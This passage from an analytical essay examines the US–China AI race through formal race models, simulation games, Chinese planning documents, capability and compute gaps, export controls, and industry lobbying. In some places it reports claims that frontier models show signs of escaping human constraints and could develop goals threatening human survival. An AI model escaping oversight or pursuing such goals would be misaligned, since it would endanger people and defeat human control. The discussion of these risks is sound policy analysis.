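In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and a team that knows it is barely ahead has to take risks to stay there. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose 50% safety, the follower would choose just under 20% and overtake it, because a slim chance of success is better for the follower than certain defeat. The leader is secure only at 30% safety, where the follower could not overtake it even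 by taking no precautions.

With a lead of 0.6, the leader could maintain 60% safety and still win the race. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a big lead gives the leader room to be careful. It also gives some reason to worry about efforts to measure the lead exactly, since they might reveal that it is small.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a different view of openness. In their model, too, rivals who discover that they are close cut back sharply on safety to win. But rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this effect is usually the larger one, which makes openness safer than each side knowing only its own strength. Openness is more dangerous only when a small lead almost decides the race. Such races are usually the most dangerous with or without openness, which is worrying if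 Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could settle the contest.

Being wrong about a rival can be worse than knowing nothing about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. So politicians who exaggerate China's progress could make American AI less safe even if China never responds.

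### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when two states would deploy a technology they do not yet fully understand. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and defeat reduces the loser's utility by its level of enmity, which is again less than 1. A state that learns enough can use the technology safely, so waiting is worthwhile if the rival doesn't win first.

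In one example, enmity is low, at 0.3, and each attempt with the modest version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the risk from the powerful version is above about 20%, both states wait, and if they draw level they deploy only the modest version. If it is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Suppose researchers cut the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%. States that would have run a 5% risk per attempt would then run a 16% risk, even though the technology is safer.

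This complicates a proposal by Rendall and colleagues, who want countries to share solutions to the alignment problem, even with rivals. They argue that no country gains if another loses control of superintelligence. Stafford and colleagues would sometimes rather wait until safety research can reduce the danger substantially, because a partial fix may encourage a government to deploy a system it had been afraid of. Researchers could also work on making weaker systems safer, so that states have less reason to use the strongest ones.

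The two positions differ less than they seem to. When enmity is high, states already deploy the most powerful version they have, so making it safer reduces the risk. Sharing safety improvements is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals who are still being careful. If American and Chinese developers already release almost everything they can build, sharing can't make them much less careful. But OpenAI's pause in 2026 suggests that some caution remains, and a fix that only seemed to solve the problem could end that caution.

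In their model, when enmity is high, the most dangerous rival can be one that is behind but still has a chance of winning. It cannot expect to win by being careful, so it gambles, and the leader may deploy early to finish the race before the gamble goes wrong. The risk falls if the laggard catches up, because both can then be more careful. It also falls if the laggard is so far behind that even recklessness would not help, because it then gives up.

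In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a bigger known lead always allows the leader more safety. Neither model can be used to predict whether the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would make China give up or make it desperate, because both express a lead in units of capability or knowledge, not months. Stafford and colleagues favor reducing enmity, since enmity never lowers the risk in their model and often raises it. They do not recommend that other countries try to adjust the gap by helping one side.

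A bargain might also prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a similar bargain.

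### What players did in 43 simulated races

In a simulation game, people make the decisions that a model would derive from equations. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

A game usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represented two years. A team chose two policy actions and divided up its research effort before knowing what the others were doing, and it could keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice. The research led towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A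 team that deployed it rolled dice to find out whether it was safe.

The three facilitators each listed what they had learned, and a fourth author who had not run any games led them in grouping the answers into twelve recurring patterns. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI in the same final turn. In quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from getting there, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories.

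Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one usually cheated. Yet good endings almost always required coordination, and many involved a pause before AGI. In almost every game, the facilitators offered the deploying team a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

These results are partly a product of the design. The facilitators helped create the game, decided the outcomes of players' moves and then wrote the paper. They designed the game so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early, so it is unsurprising that governments reacted too slowly. They also had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The attacks by runners-up mainly show what these players thought a losing government would do, though Katzke and Futerman cite them as evidence that a race could lead to war.

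The teams' refusal to wait is harder to dismiss. Most groups came from circles interested in AI risk, so one would expect them to be more careful than real executives. But they were playing to win, the game was about to end, and their decisions couldn't hurt anyone. OpenAI has waited when none of these teams did, though with a much less powerful system.

### How real governments differ from players

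Nearly all of these models treat a country as one decision-maker. But America has several leading developers, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* resemble OpenAI and Anthropic at least as much as they resemble Washington and Beijing. Better relations with China would lower the enmity between the governments but not the competition between the companies. The simulation games did treat governments and companies separately, and American companies in them often acted without their government's knowledge. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican after an election in the games, other countries could no longer rely on earlier agreements.

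Participants who played the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those who played the American government. This is weak evidence about how Beijing would act, because the groups came mostly from Britain and the United States and none of the in-person games took place in China. Even American participants found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

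The equations also assume that both sides know which game they are playing. A government that thinks the risk of losing control is negligible will see a prisoner's dilemma, while a rival that takes the risk seriously will see a stag hunt. The rival may then hold back at first, but race once it understands how the other government sees the risk. Governments may also knowingly accept a high risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind.

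Governments also choose between racing and holding back more than once. In December 2025, five months after his administration published its plan for winning the race, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee, as Babic and Wong recount. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either.

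## Whether China and the United States pursue the same goal

In models of a race between two countries, both pursue the same goal. If China mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals while American developers want superintelligence, both could succeed, and an American slowdown would not make China the winner. Official texts and measurements can each settle part of the question of whether the goals differ. A published plan shows what a government has told its officials to work towards, though the government may have left out its most important project. Test scores, chips and money show what a country's developers can do, whatever its leaders intend.

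### What Beijing has told its officials to do

China's State Council (2025) published its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative on 26 August 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) lists six fields in which the use of AI is to expand: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and global cooperation. The initiative calls for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, according to a translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy".

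These are targets for using AI, and none requires China to have the world's best model. Hong Kong's South China Morning Post noted that the directive stops short of pursuing AGI, but saw wider ambitions in its emphasis on foundational capabilities. The targets may also be easier to meet than they sound. Elsewhere, Chinese planners count AI-enabled phones and computers as smart devices, so someone who replaces an old phone might count as an adopter.

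The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, carries more weight because ministries and provinces use such plans to decide what to fund and regulate. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published by AI Safety in China, counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* counts more than 50 in the draft. The counts probably differ because they use different versions of the text and different counting rules.

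The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI once. In Euclera's English translation, the planners encourage work on several technologies, including AI agents and robots, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. AI Safety in China considers the wording deliberately cautious, since exploring pathways does not commit anyone to a date or method. The Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without all the associations AGI has for Americans. A list of brain-science projects contains a related phrase, not counted here as a mention of AGI, about plans to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Even with that phrase included, the plan gives the subject very little space, though it covers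 others, such as irrigation districts, in detail.

The planners are much more insistent about chips. They promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other technologies where China is weak. They also want feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". Such a cluster could train a frontier model or run software for thousands of factories, so studying one is consistent with either goal.

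China still aims to compete. Its planners want to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", and the United States Studies Centre in Australia traces AI Plus back to the 2017 ambition of global leadership by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati expects the planners to bet heavily on AI but warns that this does not guarantee success.

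### Why spreading AI may matter more than inventing it

A government that cared only about national power could still have good reason to prioritise the widespread use of AI. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that benefits most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy, even if another country invented it. Ding links Britain's rise to the spread of the steam engine, and America's later overtaking of Britain to its widespread adoption of electricity. Marielle Düh summarises the theory in the Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race*, published in November 2026.

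Suppose the best American model raises output by 12% at the firms that use it, and those firms produce a quarter of the country's output. Total US output then rises by 3%. If a slightly worse Chinese model raises output by 10% at firms that produce half of China's output, China's total rises by 5%.

Düh thinks Chinese policy follows much the same logic, and she suggests that China may be taking a different path toward a different goal. But Ding's theory does not predict that China will come out ahead. China has only set a target of 90% adoption, and American firms may put AI to work faster than Chinese ones. The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American AI, which is a diffusion policy too.

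Aschenbrenner could reply that AI, unlike steam engines, may come to do the research that improves it. Ding's examples are therefore a better guide to ordinary business use of AI over the next few years than to what would follow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves itself.

China's emphasis on applying AI extends to its military. According to Janes, the defence publisher, the Five-Year Plan prioritises a transition to "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and unmanned systems. China can compete with the United States for military power without trying to build a superintelligence.

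### An American story about China

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in the second half of 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and regarded current methods as promising but probably inadequate. They added that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target, that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and that the government was promoting AI to move the economy away from cheap exports.

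Kulacki (2025) of the Union of Concerned Scientists reports in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that a Chinese AI expert gave a similar account at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. The expert said there was some interest in AGI, but that it drove neither Party policy nor the investments of entrepreneurs and local governments. This is some evidence, although Kulacki does not name the expert, and a Chinese academic abroad has good reason to be reassuring.

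China's leading developers, by contrast, say they are aiming for AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said it remains a key goal for the company, and Düh reports similar ambitions from Yang Zhilin, the founder of its competitor Moonshot AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

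Much of the contrast between the countries comes from comparing American companies with the Chinese government. Both governments want AI used throughout their economies and their own technology used abroad, and neither has announced a state project to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves observed that the Trump administration seemed sceptical of AGI and cared more about the global position of American technology. Among the companies, OpenAI and DeepSeek both want AGI. Officials in the two countries do talk differently, and Beijing has published nothing like the American plan's opening line about a race for global dominance. But the argument that China isn't racing applies to the Chinese state and doesn't automatically extend to Chinese labs.

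### Chinese warnings about losing control

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025, and their account of what Chinese policy circles believe may already be out of date. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. Beijing has also released a safety framework with a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The AI researcher Zeng Yi told People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, that it was better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush. The interviewer remarked that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence at full speed.

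On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy cited by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

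The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan writes more about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and the shortage of computing power in poor countries. He or she does not ask anyone to slow down, but proposes that countries start with uncontroversial work such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and blames unnamed countries for destroying trust with repeated export controls. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and that others may read the essay as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. The wording was deliberate, though, as the journal's editors repeated the whole passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an excerpt on its website.

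The essay makes it harder to say that Chinese policymakers regard such AI as a foreign fantasy, though it gives no sign that they want to build it first. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to race once they recognized AGI's importance, but leaders who believe that a superintelligence might escape its makers' control also have a reason to want nobody to build one. Whether they race may depend, as in a stag hunt, on what they think Washington is doing.

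### What a plan can leave out

The near absence of AGI from the Five-Year Plan is good evidence against a broad national mobilisation, because Beijing would have to tell thousands of officials what to do. It is poor evidence against a single secret laboratory, because a Chinese government with a project like the Manhattan Project, which was secret, would be unlikely to describe it in a document that foreign analysts search for every mention of AI.

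That laboratory would still need many thousands of advanced chips, a large supply of electricity and some of the country's best researchers. China is short of such chips, so a secret project on the scale of OpenAI's would probably have to take them from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and outsiders might notice when those companies fell behind. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI development has so far lacked the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's leading labs publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download, which would be odd if China regarded those models as weapons.

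A bigger problem with relying on plans is that leaders can change their minds. The clusters and engineers that China assembles for its factories would also be useful in a race to AGI. How quickly China could join such a race depends on how far behind its developers are now.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Düh cites estimates that Chinese frontier capabilities are three to six months behind American ones, with the gap closing. Analysts usually measure such a gap by giving models from both countries the same tests and finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese score. If a Chinese model scores 60 in July and an American one first reached 60 in March, the gap is four months. If American scores rise by two points a month, an error of only four points in the Chinese score changes the estimate by two months.

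Another method is to compare the release dates of similar models. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1, a gap within the range Düh gives for November 2026. The two figures come from different methods and can only be compared roughly, but they are hardly proof that the gap has been closing since early 2025.

The choice of test can even change which country appears to be ahead. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI's development and governance, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth of 189 models in an overall ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but first on a test of writing code for websites. Zhou also reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding software vulnerabilities. Zhou thinks the gap is steadily narrowing and may have chosen results that support that view, as companies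 do when they announce a model. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which raises the models' scores more than their usefulness.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any that American labs withhold from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Chinese labs may also be withholding models, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

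Figures on use look better for China. Zhang (张, 2026), in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. Weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, measured in tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes), has risen steeply since February 2026 and overtaken that of American ones. According to Zhou, Chinese models cost a fraction as much as comparable American ones, in some cases less than a tenth, so customers can use far more tokens for the same money. The data also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. But they do show that many customers with a free choice find Chinese models good enough, and Zhang names Siemens and Airbnb among the companies that have turned to them.

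Patent counts are an even worse measure of frontier AI capability. Düh reports that China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12.1%, yet Chinese models are behind American ones.

### Computing power and money

The American lead looks much bigger in compute. Parrack's 2026 estimate was about nine to one. Analysts estimate such ratios by counting chips, using sales figures or the size and power supply of data centres, and multiplying by each type's performance. They disagree about how many chips smugglers have brought into China, how to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and how much work China's own chips do in practice. These details can change the ratio substantially. If analysts count one unit of Chinese compute for every nine American units but miss another half unit in China, the true ratio is six to one.

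Chinese sources confirm the shortage but not the ratio. In August 2026 the industry newspaper China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2026) admitted that the country's supply of computing power was still inadequate and that some of its technology was catching up. The admission is credible because the same article urged China to win the initiative in global competition.

A country with a ninth of the compute can be only months behind, partly because following takes less compute than leading. Developers who know that a method works don't have to run all the failed experiments that led to it, and they may be able to distil a stronger model. Chinese labs also design their models to save compute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), but according to Zhou it activates only about 104 billion of them at a time, less than 4%.

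Comparisons of investment depend heavily on what they include. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the leading frontier companies were together investing hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AGI. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that give a few developed countries 91% of the venture capital in AI and 87% of large models. China calls itself a developing country. If the World Bank also excludes it from the developed group, China shares the remaining 9% of venture capital with most of the world.

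But venture capital excludes what Alibaba and Google spend out of their own profits, and most government support. The figure for models is just as hard to interpret. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China alone, which would be hard to reconcile with a 13% share unless the World Bank counts only the more important ones.

State investment is the hardest to add up. China's Five-Year Plan lists government investment funds, tax deductions for research, purchases of computing services and prizes for solving set problems. One analyst may count only direct spending on AI, while another may include every state-backed fund that could invest in it. American figures have a similar problem. Zhou presents the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project as part of the US government's AI policy, but OpenAI and its commercial partners run it. A total for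 either government means little without an explanation of what it includes.

### What the chip controls have slowed

Washington has tried since October 2022 to keep the compute gap wide. Paul Triolo, a critic of the policy, describes the later rounds of export controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 article in The Cairo Review. The Commerce Department changed the performance limits for chips, restricted more chipmaking tools and added many Chinese companies to its blacklist. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay within the rules. In April 2025 the US government banned that chip too, because it was good at running trained models. Eight months later Trump agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

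The controls have not kept Chinese labs from building models close to the frontier. Triolo cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as proof, and writes that even Eric Schmidt, who chaired NSCAI, had by then more or less conceded that the controls had failed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. He thought it was overrated, and said that with unlimited compute "they might become a closer competitor". Clark is not neutral, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and lobbies for tighter controls, but the shortage that Chinese industry reports fits his argument.

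Triolo and Clark can both be right. A country with few chips can gather enough to train a handful of excellent models, but it will still struggle to run as many experiments as its rival, serve hundreds of millions of users, or run large numbers of AI agents. The controls therefore probably limit the quantity of Chinese AI more than the quality of its best model. That effect hardly shows in today's test scores, but it could become large if AI took over AI research. Abroad, China can partly get around the shortage because its leading labs publish their weights, which lets a company in Germany or Brazil run a Chinese model on its own chips.

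Nobody can measure how much the controls have slowed China overall, because nobody can observe a China with free access to chips. Kulacki concedes this but still concludes that American restrictions have failed to slow Chinese technology, which does not follow. A gap of three to six months is a real achievement for Washington if Chinese labs would have caught up by now without the controls. If they would have been just as far behind anyway, the controls have achieved nothing at the frontier. There is also no clear before-and-after comparison, because Washington has changed the rules so often and chips bought before a ban keep working for years.

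Kulacki also mentions the view that the restrictions sped China up by forcing it to rely on itself. The plan's "unconventional measures" for chips fit this view. But the State Council was already worried about high-end chips in 2017, five years before the controls, so American policy cannot be the only cause. The harm from the controls is easier to see. Triolo estimates that they cost the global chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, and China retaliated by restricting critical minerals and rare earths.

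### The race among American companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies", which use the prospect of Chinese AGI as their justification. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson instead describes two barely controlled races at once, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

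The closest contest at the frontier is plausibly among American companies. If every Chinese lab closed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. If Chinese models are three to six months behind, the company most likely to overtake an American leader next month is another American company. But nobody has measured how much of each company's haste is due to Chinese rivals and how much to American ones, and executives who cite China when they ask for fewer rules may believe what they say.

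Chinese competition does change what American companies do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves credit Chinese open-weight models with changing American companies' decisions about publishing weights, including OpenAI's. When a customer like Siemens can switch to a cheaper Chinese model, American developers have to respond with lower prices or better products. The pressure on Chinese companies also comes largely from within China. The expert in Tokyo described hundreds of small and medium-sized developers competing to release useful products, and said they were more interested in robots and manufacturing than their American counterparts.

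If the leading American developers are competing more closely with each other than with Chinese labs, Congress could slow them down without China's agreement, since they are all subject to American law. A rule that applied to all of them would not change their ranking, but it could let Chinese labs catch up. That would matter less if the Chinese government mostly wants AI for factories, and more if Liang and Yang get the chips they want.

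### What this means for the three claims

Describing the two countries as racing toward the same goal fits their companies better than their governments. Leading labs in both countries want to build AGI. The governments are rivals for markets, military power and technological leadership, but nothing Beijing has published shows it trying to be first to superintelligence.

So far, the evidence is against the prediction of a lasting advantage, at least for models that anyone can test. American developers have had more chips and money throughout, but competitors have still followed within months. The extreme version of the prediction has not been tested.

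The prescription to put speed first has the least support, because knowing how many months behind a rival is doesn't show whether hurrying is worth the added danger. The size of the lead does limit what America could do alone. A lead of three to six months would not cover the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thought a leader might need, unless the labs are further ahead in private. A more modest slowdown would give up less of that lead, and less still if Beijing means what it has written about its priorities.

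## How the race argument affects regulation and public opinion

The evidence that winning the race would bring a lasting advantage is weak so far, but the race argument is effective in Washington. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Companies have long tried this in submissions, advertisements, testimony and campaign spending. This record is good evidence of what they wanted, but much weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

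### What companies have asked for

Technology companies were using the race argument to seek public money and oppose privacy rules and antitrust action years before ChatGPT. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. His prepared notes, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

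Defence contractors used the race argument to sell to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post with the message "America Must Win the AI War".

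OpenAI made the most thorough use of the race argument in March 2025, when the US government asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's reply, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, expand government use of AI, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Paying authors would raise OpenAI's costs and perhaps not DeepSeek's, but the same reasoning could be used to exempt OpenAI from taxes.

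Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company recommends what suits its own business. The race argument can be used to justify both selling chips to China and banning their sale, so lawmakers still have to work out which policy would keep America ahead.

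### From hearings to bills

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives invoked rivalry between nations and linked unfettered AI development to American values. Several senators then made the same link. The witnesses seem to have influenced them, though the senators may have already held this view, since the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had told Congress much the same in 2021.

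In 2024, opponents used the race argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". California's legislature passed the bill anyway, but the governor vetoed it.

In 2025 the fight moved to Congress, where House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said America should beat China by innovating and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Arbel and Tokson collected similar statements from the campaign for the moratorium. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state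 system will only slow us down". Advertisements included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand."

The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025, but the Senate struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that invoking China does not always get a measure passed.

The lobbyist was right that complying with fifty different laws costs more than complying with one. That supports a single federal law, which could be as strict as any state's, rather than no law. Google asked for a national framework to replace state laws on frontier models, although it wanted one in which innovation could thrive.

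Technology companies and investors have since put money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. According to Transformer, the group raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

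### How deregulation could spread from one country to the other

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, explains in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* what can happen when such arguments succeed. An American official who expects the winner to gain a lasting lead will care more about gaining a month than about the accidents a safety rule might prevent, and so will put off the rule until America has won. Chinese officials reason the same way and keep their own rules flexible. Neither government wants a treaty with binding limits, because they might slow it more than its rival. International agreements then become mere statements of principle. Both countries end up with less safe AI, possibly without either gaining on the other.

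China fits this account only partly. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to require a licence for any generative AI service, but it kept security assessments and strict rules on content. The search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

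The Chinese rules also pose a problem for American opponents of regulation. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. By then China's binding rules on generative AI had been in force for more than a year.

According to Abiri, giving up regulation to win the race makes sense only if three things are true: the lead lasts, regulation significantly slows development, and being first improves security more than the missing safeguards reduce it. He doubts all three. As evidence that the lead may not last, he cites a ranking based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

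Abiri's evidence on the second is mixed. Britain's financial regulator ran a "sandbox" in which companies could try out new products under supervision. It authorised them 40% faster than usual, and those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator may have picked promising companies that would have attracted more money anyway. Abiri also points out that the US drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Even so, a ten-month review would be longer than the three to six months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

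A safety test before release can take far less than ten months, so the length of the test matters more than whether there is one. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

On the third, he argues that a country's own unregulated AI can endanger it. He expects cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. An American lead over China would not protect Americans from a terrorist who used an American model.

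Arbel and Tokson object that the race framing cuts short the usual comparison of costs and benefits. Governments weigh technological leadership against safety for medicines, coal-fired power plants and cars, and could do the same for AI. Without a race, they argue, companies would still compete but would have time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued. A race either puts real pressure on companies to hurry or gives those that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". Arbel and Tokson also fear that armed forces in a hurry will leave too many decisions to AI.

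They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads rest on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. If America's AI lead comes to rest on chips and power plants in the same way, it should survive an extra month of testing.

### President Trump's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay asking developers to slow down, and reporters asked Trump about it the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. He said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

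On Monday Trump wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He had already argued that a slowdown would be a mistake, and now he was also suggesting that people who wanted one were serving China's interests.

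Trump also wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot". If so, it could slow down a little and still be ahead, since a slowdown is most dangerous when the lead is small.

He may have been more concerned about the economy than about China. In the same post he pleaded, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" The Associated Press notes that building AI infrastructure had accounted for much of the economic growth in his second term, and that share prices slipped on Monday at the prospect of less construction.

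Congress was unlikely to act without Trump. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said it would not lead on AI safety, according to Chen (2026) in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Johnson accepted the need for guardrails but called losing America's edge a threat to national security. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant safety legislation unlikely until major incidents had occurred.

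By this time, the companies no longer controlled how the race argument was used. Altman, who had warned of a Chinese AGI project in 2017, now supported Amodei and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump used the race with China as an argument against both of them. Trump and Amodei still agreed on staying ahead of China, but they disagreed about how far the lead allowed democracies to slow down. Amodei wanted them to slow down only as far as they could while keeping that lead.

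The race framing doesn't always mean leaving companies alone, either. Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and it had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. A government that puts speed first would be unlikely to ban a leading American model. Trump seems to object more to general rules than to government power over AI companies.

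The slowdown also met resistance abroad. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the slowdown an American containment strategy and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

### When companies loosen their own commitments

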